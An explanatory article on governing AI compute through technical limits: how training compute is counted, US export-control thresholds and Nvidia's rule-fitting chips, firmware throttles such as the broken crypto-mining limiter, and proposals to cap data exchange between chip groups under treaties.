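# Technical Limits on AI Chips and Software as a Means of Governing Compute

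## What compute is and what it means to limit access to it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For the most capable systems, it comes almost entirely from specialised processors in large data centres, and since 2022 governments have increasingly treated control over access to those processors as a way to govern AI. Most of the resulting rules are purely legal, such as a ban on a sale or a requirement that a company report a large training project. A technical limit is built into the chip, the software that operates it or the service that rents it out. It might slow the chip down, stop it from running without a valid permit, or provide evidence of roughly where it is. Some technical limits have been in consumer products for years, while others are designs that nobody has yet built.

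### Chips, clusters and models

An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI work in data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. It is also called an accelerator or a GPU (graphics processing unit), the latter because GPUs were first built to draw computer graphics. Developers of large models connect thousands of these chips with fast links to form a cluster, which works on one problem as if it were a single machine.

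During training, chips process an enormous amount of text, images or other data and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Running a model, called inference, takes far less hardware than training it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips. But a popular product runs a great many copies, which together need a lot of hardware. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development.

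A chip's usefulness depends on how fast it can move data as well as how fast it can do arithmetic. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory and write results back. If data arrive too slowly, the arithmetic units sit idle. Chips in a cluster must also exchange intermediate results. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which they can do this, and a slow link can hold up the whole cluster. A government or a designer can therefore make a chip much less useful for AI by limiting either kind of bandwidth, even if its arithmetic speed stays the same.

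Two layers of software sit between the user and the chip. Firmware is low-level software that is stored on the device and controls how the hardware behaves. The driver is a program on the host computer that passes work to the chip. Many controls in either layer rely on digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to compute a short code from a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code was made with the secret key and that nobody has altered the file since. A chip that carries its manufacturer's public key can therefore reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. A chip with its own secret key can also sign statements about itself, which is called attestation.

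### How to count compute

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations per second. The first measures an amount and the second a speed, like kilometres and kilometres per hour, and rules about compute use both. The formula that connects them, which Sevilla, Heim and colleagues give in nearly this form, is:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed actually used × time**

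This share, called utilisation, is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation* puts it at 30–50% for typical large training runs.

An H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s when it works with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10^18 operations per second and needs about 25 million seconds, or 290 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above that total, until the order was revoked in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed it was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, by Epoch AI's median estimate. If all of them could work on one training run at 40% utilisation, they would reach 10^26 FLOP in less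 than two days.

A limit can act on any factor in the formula. Export rules reduce the number of chips, a throttle reduces the speed of each, slow memory or slow links lower utilisation, and an expiring permit cuts the time. But the factors multiply, so a developer can make up for a loss in one with a gain in another. A developer whose chips run at a tenth of full speed can buy ten times as many or train for ten times as long. A larger cluster costs more and is harder to keep busy, so buying more chips doesn't fully make up for the lost speed, but a speed limit on its own mostly raises the price of a training run.

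Outsiders who do not know what hardware a developer used can sometimes estimate the number of operations from the model itself. Training a standard language model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (word fragment) in the training data, so a model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP. Neither this method nor estimating from hardware is exact. Even the estimates that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction. The developers of one medical model did not say what number format they used, which alone made the estimate uncertain by a factor of four. An outsider who estimates 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore cannot tell whether a developer exceeded a threshold of 10^26.

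The formula also leaves out compute used after training. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing rules on compute are based on the assumption that a model gains its abilities during one long, expensive computation in one place. But developers can get better answers from a finished model by using more compute on each question, for instance by running many copies in parallel and choosing among their attempts, and this extra compute does not count towards a training threshold.

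### Why governments look to compute

An AI system needs data, algorithms and skilled people as well as compute. Sastry and colleagues, from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms produce it. They rate compute "high" on all four counts and give no other input a "high" on any. These ratings are their own judgement, though they give concrete reasons for them.

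Large AI clusters are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a data centre for such clusters can cover several football fields and needs building permits and a large power connection. Owners could hide some sites underground or inside other industrial plants. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are computing, which is harder to determine.

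Compute is excludable because a user must either possess a chip or rent time on one, and whoever holds the chip can cut the user off. It is also finite, because nobody else can use a chip's capacity while one customer is using it. Information is harder to restrict because people can copy a published algorithm or a leaked file of weights at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm, but failed.

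Chips are easier to quantify than the computation done on them. Inspectors can count chips, and manufacturers publish their speed, memory and bandwidth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk adds that chips already leave the factory with unique numbers that are fairly hard to remove, which a registry of owners could use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all relied on developers' own reports of how much computation a project used, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", which was too optimistic, at least about verifying use.

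The last property, concentration, is what makes it realistic to build a limit into every advanced chip. The supply chain narrows at several points:

- **Printing machines.** The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes them, after spending more than €6 billion over 17 years on their development. Low, Turner and Dean (2026), in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will produce such machines at commercial scale.
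- **Fabrication and packaging.** Taiwan's TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for the two most relevant generations of chips, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes. It also essentially controls the advanced packaging step that joins processor and memory.
- **Memory.** SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that feeds AI chips. All three were effectively sold out in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).
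- **Design.** Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon take roughly 80–85% of TSMC's advanced packaging output. For a technical limit these firms matter most, because they decide what goes into the chip and its firmware. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips in China, where a limit that the American firms adopted would have no effect.

Ownership of compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies. A few cloud companies could therefore apply a rule to much of the world's frontier AI development without any change to the chips. Whether compute will stay this governable as algorithms improve is disputed.

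### What makes a limit technical

A technical access control is a limit that a chip, software or a service enforces itself, or at least makes it possible to check. A control that relies on features of the chip or its enclosure is a hardware-enabled mechanism.

A smuggling case shows why people want technical limits on AI chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recounts how a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller and installed them in a local data centre. After inspectors had seen them there, the smuggler shipped them to China. US law prohibited the transfer, but nothing in the chips prevented it. They would have run equally well in either country, and the exporter had no reliable way to learn that they had moved. Once chips are sold, enforcing a sales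 ban depends on investigators, and CNAS points out that a shell company takes hours or days to create and can take years to uncover.

Reporting duties and voluntary promises also do not restrict what the hardware can do. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but developers report that figure themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies, which could withdraw. Either arrangement may work well with firms that intend to comply, but a technical control is meant to work even when the chip's owner does not intend to comply.

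Controls of this kind are common outside AI. When an iPhone starts, a security module checks signatures and lets only legitimate firmware and operating systems run, and related hardware stops the owner from installing unauthorised apps. Many video games use a trusted platform module, a small security chip in the player's computer, to catch cheating. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and some chip firms sell "operating licences" that let them switch off certain features remotely. AI chips from the leading makers already contain many of the parts that such controls need.

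These precedents are weaker evidence than they might seem, because commercial security hardware mostly has to withstand thieves and hobbyists. CNAS concedes that designers do not normally build it to resist a well-funded attacker who has the device in a laboratory. A government trying to unlock smuggled AI chips would be such an attacker. The US National Security Agency's Clipper chip is also a bad precedent. Its promoters presented it as a security device, but it contained a back door through which officials could read private data. Foreign buyers therefore have reason to ask whether security features in AI chips contain a back door too.

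### How the controls differ

The simplest way to sort technical controls is by what they limit. Transfer controls restrict where a chip, a model or data may go. Speed limits restrict how fast one chip, or a group of chips, may compute. Other controls cap the amount of computation or how long a chip may run. For example, each operation may use up part of a permit, and the chip slows down or stops when none of the permit is left.

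Where a control sits determines how quickly it can be deployed and how easily an owner can remove it. Circuits in the chip are the hardest to remove, but they can only be built into new chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. A manufacturer can update firmware on chips it has already sold, if the owner accepts the update. Controls in the driver are the easiest for an owner to tamper with, because the driver runs on the owner's computer. Controls in the network act on the links between chips. In a rental service, the customer never touches the hardware, so the provider can refuse a job, but this doesn't help if the provider is the one breaking the rule. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track its operations, but they are meant for debugging and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest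 basis for a meter that a hostile owner must not be able to falsify.

Controls also differ in whether they prevent a breach or only reveal one:

| Control | What it limits | Where it sits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location check from the delay of a signal | Transfer | Chip or firmware, plus outside servers | Reveals |
| Cap on a chip's speed | Speed of one chip | Chip, firmware or driver | Prevents |
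| Cap on communication between chips | Speed of a group | Chip, firmware or network | Prevents |
| Operating licence | Amount or duration of use | Chip or firmware | Prevents |
| Counter of operations | Amount of use (measures it) | Chip | Reveals |
| Identity and usage checks on customers | Transfer and amount of use | Rental service | Reveals, and lets the provider refuse |

Ansari similarly sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates them by readiness. He rates cloud companies' billing records, which show who used how many chips for how long, as available now, and tamper-resistant counters on the chip as still needing research. He argues that for international agreements, hardware need not be unbreakable as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

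A control that only reveals information about chips still needs someone to act on it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for an international mechanism to halt AI development, notes that tracking chips requires rules on what owners must report and penalties for those who do not. Designers can also combine controls that reveal information with controls that prevent use. For example, if a chip's operating licence renews only after a successful location check, a smuggled chip that fails the check is exposed and also stops running when its licence expires.

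## Limits on the speed of a chip

The most widely applied speed limits on AI chips come from US export rules. These are issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that decides which goods need an export licence. The rules have to define "too fast" in numbers that a company can calculate before it ships anything. They are legal limits and don't stop any chip from running, but Nvidia built slower chips with the limit in the hardware so that it could keep selling to China.

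### How the rules measure speed

The main number is total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives this formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation**

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI chips spend most of their time on this step. The formula contains a 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations on their datasheets. The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. So if a datasheet gives a speed in trillions of FLOP/s, TPP is that speed times the bit length.

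Nvidia's H200 does 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. AMD's MI325X does 1,307.4 trillion, so its TPP is about 20,920.

The formula includes the bit length because a chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long. The H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 1,979 × 8 again comes to about 15,800. Without this adjustment, the same chip would look twice as fast in one format as in the other. If a chip's formats give different results, the highest one counts.

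TPP is a theoretical peak, and real training runs reach well under half of it, as the earlier formula for training compute showed. Two chips with the same TPP can therefore differ a lot in practice if one has faster memory or better software. The rule counts only the chip's speed without "sparsity", a technique that lets the chip skip some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's headline figures for the H200 are twice as high because they assume sparsity.

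The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The H200's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards the area, which prevents a manufacturer from lowering the performance density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

### The thresholds from 2022 to 2026

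The first version was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which took effect that October. A chip needed a licence for export to China if its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by its bit length, was 4,800 or more and it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. The rule's example of a chip that meets the speed threshold is one that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

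Most applications for such a licence faced a presumption of denial, meaning officials would refuse them unless the exporter persuaded them otherwise. The Bureau's stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips against US national security or foreign policy interests, which included human rights. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the presumption effectively barred these exports.

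In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security removed interconnect bandwidth from the test, as the National Law Review noted. Speed alone could now make a chip subject to control, and some slower chips were covered because of their performance density. The Bureau explained that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around the speed limit with a larger number of smaller chips. If a designer cuts a fast chip into four, each piece has a quarter of the total processing performance and a quarter of the area, so the density stays the same.

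The density test also has a limit, because it applies only to chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more. If an H200 were divided into ten equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 1,580, and none would need a licence under this entry. But connecting ten chips so that they work as well as one is expensive, which is presumably why the Bureau could accept the gap.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) kept these definitions but changed how officials treat license applications. The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review, in which officials weigh each application without a default answer, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

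| Rule | Data-centre chips covered | Treatment of exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Speed × bit length of at least 4,800, and links of at least 600 GB/s | Presumption of denial |
| October 2023, upper tier | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density of at least 5.92 | Presumption of denial |
| October 2023, lower tier | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exporter notifies the Bureau, which has 25 days to object |
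| January 2026 | Controlled chips with TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s | Case-by-case review, on conditions |

The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if the chips come from a third country, or if the buyer is the foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company. The exporter must also show that its sales won't delay American orders, and an independent US laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chips' specifications.

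The total TPP of a chip model exported to China also may not exceed half the total TPP of the same model shipped to customers in the United States. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* (Lewis, 2026) cites a CNAS estimate that this would allow about 900,000 H200s or their equivalent.

Far fewer chips had arrived by the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official who oversees the Bureau, said only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to a July report, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under import licences that China also grants case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which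 had to stay outside the mainland.

Case-by-case review also gives officials a lot of discretion. A chip's TPP determines whether this procedure applies, but officials decide whether to approve the sale. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The Bureau has since applied the same unit to whole data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a November 2026 rule that requires a licence for chips going into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H200s) to Chinese-headquartered companies.

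### Chips built to fit the rules

The 2022 threshold lay just below the A100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip until the H100 replaced it. The A100 has a TPP of about 5,000 and links that run at exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s. In 2023 it modified the H100 in the same way to make the H800, which kept a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, but was legal to export because its links were slow.

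| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Links between chips (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 5,000 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19 | 900 | 4,800 |

The 2022 rule covered only chips that met thresholds for both processing performance and interconnect bandwidth, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either one. Nvidia reduced bandwidth, which mattered less to its customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security conceded in 2023 that some chips outside the original controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. It did not name them, but the A800 and H800 fit the description, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

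Both chips failed the 2023 test because slow links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Its TPP of about 2,370 is just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier begins, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 at which that tier would have covered it despite its lower TPP. The H20 therefore needed neither a licence nor a notification. The rules no longer restricted link speed and had never restricted memory speed, so Nvidia also restored the full 900 GB/s links and gave the chip faster memory than the H100.

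Nvidia changed a gaming card in the same way. The 2023 rule exempts chips not meant for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. The RTX 4090 had a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia brought out the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

Not all of this is evasion, because a threshold defines what manufacturers may sell, and the H20 does have only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. The important question is whether the rule measures the quantity the government cares about. If a rule limits only one quantity, a manufacturer can hold that quantity down and improve everything else, giving the customer the best chip the rule allows. The A800 and H800 had almost unchanged arithmetic speed because reducing a different quantity was enough to escape control, while the H20 had much lower arithmetic speed but higher memory bandwidth.

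Officials closed the H20 gap in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. Lewis recounts that the Trump administration allowed sales again four months later in return for 15% of the revenue, and that the Chinese government then rejected the chip.

The January 2026 rule deals with the problem more generally. It counts memory bandwidth, and the Bureau of Industry and Security defined the term so that designers can't hide any of it. All traffic between the processor and its memory chips must count as either memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, wherever the memory sits. Morgan Lewis points out that only models already on the American market qualify for case-by-case review, which excludes chips designed solely for export. The cap has a similar effect because it is set at half of a chip's American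 sales.

This makes it harder to design a chip around the rule, but it ties the limit to particular products. The MI325X is about 80 TPP below the new line, and the rule lists it as an example of a chip that qualifies. The 2022 line was set just below the A100. Thresholds set this way have no fixed relation to what a chip can be used for, and governments have to keep revising them as chips improve. In a little over three years, the TPP limit for chips with fast links that an exporter could hope to sell to China rose from 4,800 to 21,000.

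### Why memory speed matters more for running a model

The H20 was a poor chip for training models but a good one for running them. To see why, suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, or 70 gigabytes in total. The model writes its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read essentially all the weights from memory and do about two operations with each.

An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, so it takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the model's 70 gigabytes of weights, which it must do for each token. The arithmetic for a token takes less than half a millisecond. The chip's arithmetic units are therefore idle about 97% of the time, and making them faster would hardly help. An H100 has almost seven times the arithmetic speed, but its memory is slower, so reading the weights takes 21 milliseconds. For a single user, the H20 can produce at most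 about 57 tokens per second and the H100 about 48.

Companies that run popular models serve many users at once, so the chip can read each weight once and use it for everyone's next token. The amount of arithmetic grows with the number of users, while the time to read the weights stays the same. In this simplified example, the H20 stays ahead of the H100 until about 44 people are using the chip at once. In reality, the chip must also keep and reread a record of each user's conversation, so memory speed matters even with many users. Reading a long question is mostly arithmetic, though, because the chip can process all the question's tokens together.

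Training is like reading a very long question. The developer already has the text, so the chips can process thousands of tokens in each pass through the weights, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100s needed about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. At the same utilisation, 10,000 H20s would need more than five years. Finishing in 290 days would require about 67,000 H20s.

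A limit on TPP alone thus mainly restricts training, while a limit on memory bandwidth mainly restricts use. But the two have become harder to separate, because developers now do part of their training by having a model attempt many tasks and reinforcing the attempts that succeed. Producing those attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, so fast memory helps there too. A rule intended to slow training without affecting ordinary use would therefore be less precise today than in 2022.

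### Three ways to make a chip slower

A manufacturer can design a slow chip from the start, with fewer arithmetic units or narrower connections to memory. Nobody can unlock the missing circuits later, because they were never built. But a new design takes years and is expensive, and the manufacturer has to produce it separately from its other chips.

Making a fast chip and disabling parts of it at the factory is much cheaper than designing a slower one. Manufacturers routinely do this for commercial reasons. Large chips often come off the production line with a few faulty cores, which the maker switches off, typically by burning out tiny fuses, before selling the chip. The H100 that most customers buy has 132 of its 144 core groups switched on. The same method lets a company produce a slower export version within weeks, as Nvidia's speed with the A800 suggests. The disabled parts stay off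 permanently only if the maker disables them properly. In 2009 AMD sold processors with three working cores, and many owners found that they could turn on a fourth.

The remaining option is to leave the hardware intact and throttle it in firmware or in the driver. This is the most flexible method because the manufacturer can apply it to chips already sold, lift it for a trusted customer, or slow down only one kind of work. But anyone who manages to change the software or feed it false information can still run the chip at full speed.

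The export rules account for this difference, at least partly. The 2022 limit on links applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed speed, so a chip whose fast links were slowed only by software would still have needed a licence. Nvidia said the A800 could not be programmed to exceed the limit. For arithmetic speed, the rules use the theoretical maximum, which is presumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. The laboratory tests that the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced in 2026 check this figure on real chips, but the rule does not specify how a laboratory should distinguish a slow chip from a fast one slowed by its firmware.

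### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best-known public test of a software throttle on Nvidia's chips involved cryptocurrency mining rather than AI. In early 2021, gaming cards were scarce, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum. Miners earned coins by running enormous numbers of repetitive calculations on their cards. Nvidia wanted the cards to go to gamers, and it had a separate line of products to sell to miners.

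When Nvidia's RTX 3060 graphics card went on sale in February 2021, its software cut the speed of Ethereum mining by about half when it detected specific features of the mining calculation. Games ran at full speed. A company spokesman said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

Nvidia's mining limiter failed within three weeks, and by mid-March some owners were mining at full speed. Nvidia released a revised version in May and extended it to other new cards in the same family, but not to those it had already sold. The revised limiter worked better, but miners had recovered about 70% of full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. Four months later Ethereum stopped using mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

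The revised limiter worked as Nvidia intended for about three months, and for another nine it still reduced mining speed somewhat. A miner who needed a given output had to buy more cards, at a time when mining was very profitable. This is a reasonable result for a measure meant to raise someone's costs for a year. An export control or an international agreement would usually need to hold for longer, since a data-centre chip stays useful for several years. The A100, for example, dates from 2020 and was still worth controlling in 2023.

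### What carries over to data-centre chips

A throttle on AI chips would probably last longer than the mining limiter on gaming cards did. Mining on a gaming card was legal, so an owner who defeated the limiter risked very little, and one published workaround could serve a great many owners. A large cloud company, by contrast, depends on the manufacturer for repairs and new chips, has much to lose in court, and could not easily keep a deliberate breach secret because too many employees would know about it. Data-centre chips also have stronger security features, including attestation, which would let an outsider detect altered firmware.

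None of this helps much against an owner who is already breaking the law. A smuggler's customer has no warranty to lose and can keep the chips off any network through which they might be reported. If a government backs that customer, it can hire better engineers than the miners had and give them as many chips to take apart as they want.

Such attackers might also target the manufacturer. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ stole internal files from Nvidia and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the mining limiter, which held back a few hundred dollars' worth of speed per card. If a manufacturer held the secrets that kept hundreds of thousands of AI chips slow, attackers would have far more to gain by stealing them.

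A throttle that targets one kind of work has an additional weakness, because the software must recognise that work. Ethereum mining was unusually easy to recognise because it was one fixed calculation, and miners could not change it and still mine Ethereum. AI training has no fixed form. Training and running a model both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, and a developer can rearrange the calculation until the software no longer recognises it. A flat cap on a chip's speed avoids this problem but also slows harmless work.

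There is some evidence that limits set at the factory last longer. Chinese companies have had A800s since 2022 and H20s since 2024, and have strong reasons to want them faster, but no owner is widely known to have restored the missing speed. This is weak evidence, since an owner who succeeded would probably keep quiet about it, but the mining limiter was broken within a month. For chips that go to a buyer who may want to break the limit, disabling the hardware looks safer. A firmware throttle makes more sense for chips whose owners are within reach of the law or inspectors, and whose speed someone may later want to restore.

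## Limits on how fast chips can exchange data

A developer can make up for slow chips by buying more of them, but only if the chips can work together. Some proposals therefore leave each chip at full speed and limit how fast it can exchange data with other chips. Training a large model takes far more communication between chips than answering questions with it, so such a limit could in principle block large training runs and leave ordinary use almost unaffected.

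### Why training needs fast links

In a typical large training run, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different parts of the training text. For each batch, every group calculates gradients, which are numbers that show how much each weight should change. The groups then average their gradients before they start the next batch, because otherwise their copies of the model would become different. There is one gradient for each weight, so each exchange is about as large as the model.

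For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, each synchronisation transfers 140 GB. A 900 GB/s link takes about 0.16 seconds to transfer that much data, and a 1 GB/s link takes 140 seconds. If the chips take six seconds to compute each batch, the slower link leaves them idle about 96% of the time.

Answering text queries needs much less bandwidth, because only the user's text has to enter the group of chips and only the answer has to leave. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes 17 bits, or just over two bytes, so a group that generates 10,000 tokens per second sends out about 21 kilobytes per second.

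The chips inside the group still need fast links, because a large model is spread over many of them. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) calculates that DeepSeek-V3 could generate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for a user if its chips were connected at 50 GB/s, and about 1,200 at 900 GB/s. This difference explains why the proposals limit data entering or leaving a group, not data moving within it.

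### The fixed set

Kulp and colleagues proposed the "fixed set" in 2024, in work for the research organisation RAND. Chips in a set exchange data at full speed with one another and only slowly with everything else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions. In one, the manufacturer or installer chooses the chips when assembling the set. In the other, each chip has a cap on its number of partners, and a regulator can raise or lower the cap later.

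Both versions require a chip to identify the chip it is connected to. Each chip would carry its own secret key. In a standard exchange, one chip sends a random number, and the other signs it and returns the signature with a manufacturer's certificate confirming that its key is genuine. The random number has to be new each time, or an impostor could replay an old signature. If the other chip is on the permitted list, the two agree on an encryption key and begin to exchange data. A chip would shut itself down if it detected changed firmware or an extra device in its set.

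It is less clear which component should enforce the limit. Cluster management software already tracks all the connected chips, but the owner controls that software. Chips and network switches are harder to tamper with, but they can detect only their immediate neighbours. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all data that leaves a chip and controlling who gets the keys, so that an outside chip could not read the data. The H100 has circuits that encrypt its traffic with the host computer, but not its direct links to other chips. Nvidia advertises encryption on those links for its later Blackwell generation.

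Limiting how many others each chip may exchange data with doesn't by itself limit the size of a cluster. In one common way of averaging gradients, the chips form a ring and each passes data to the next, so a chip limited to two partners could still belong to a ring of 10,000. To prevent this, chips have to be divided into closed groups and exchange data only within their own group, which a regulator could arrange by issuing a separate key to each group.

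Chips in large clusters fail regularly, so the owner of a closed group needs a way to admit replacements without being able to admit extra chips. O'Gara and colleagues list this as an open question. They also point out that an attacker would not have to break every chip. A few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients from one group to another. With a throttle on each chip's speed, by contrast, the owner has to defeat the throttle on every chip. Data could also leave a closed group through the host computer, although more slowly.

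Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that governments could export network-limited chips to countries that would not be allowed to buy normal ones. The 2022 US export rule had a similar effect by accident because it set a threshold for link speed, though that threshold was far higher than any now proposed.

### A cap that inspectors can check

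Adding new security circuits to chips already in use is difficult. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose a version for treaties that puts the limit in the network equipment around the chips. They assume that the cheater is a well-funded government with skilled engineers.

One example design divides a data centre into groups of 128 chips. Each group connects to the outside through a device with a physical switch that sets its speed to either 400 gigabits per second or one megabit (125 kilobytes) per second. Inspectors visit at random, and cameras watch the switches and cables between visits. A metal enclosure around each group would block hidden radio links. The inspectors never need to see the code, the weights or the data, which a government or company would be least willing to show them.

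Scher and Thiergart derived the cap from published figures for Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Meta trained it in groups of 128 H100s, and each batch took about 6.2 seconds. The table shows how much data would have to enter or leave one such group.

| Activity | Data per second |
|---|---|
| Training, with an exchange after every batch | 131 GB each way |
| Training with exchanges 100 times rarer and 100 times smaller | 13.1 MB each way |
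| **Proposed cap** | **125 KB each way** |
| Reading users' text | 85 KB in |
| Writing answers | 17 KB out |

Ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as reading text. The second row is a rough allowance for training methods designed to reduce communication. Even with those methods, the cap would make the training run take about 100 times as long.

Developers can also split a model by its layers. Each group of chips holds a few layers and passes its intermediate results to the next group. This needs less communication than exchanging gradients, but still too much for the cap. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a deep, narrow model split over 128 groups could train on only 12.5 tokens per second. If compression made this 100 times faster, training would still be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's.

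A single group could train a model without crossing any border, but only slowly. At 40% utilisation, 128 H100s perform about 5 × 10^16 operations per second, so they would need about 63 years to reach 10^26 FLOP. Faster chips would shorten this time, so a treaty would do better to define the group by its total speed than by its number of chips.

The cap would also hinder honest users, because loading Llama 3.1 into a group's memory through it would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting operators switch to the fast setting occasionally, such as once every 48 hours. This could become a loophole, because at 400 gigabits per second a group could send out a full copy of the weights in about 16 seconds. Groups could train separately for two days and then average their results. They would process about 28,000 batches between exchanges, far more than the few hundred in the tests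 that Scher and Thiergart cite, so the model would probably be much worse. Equipment that allowed high speed only for incoming data would close most of this loophole.

Scher and Thiergart rate their scheme's feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years. A government that left the treaty could quickly undo the scheme just by flipping the switches. They see this partly as an advantage, because countries may be more willing to join an agreement they can leave.

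#### How much room does ordinary use need?

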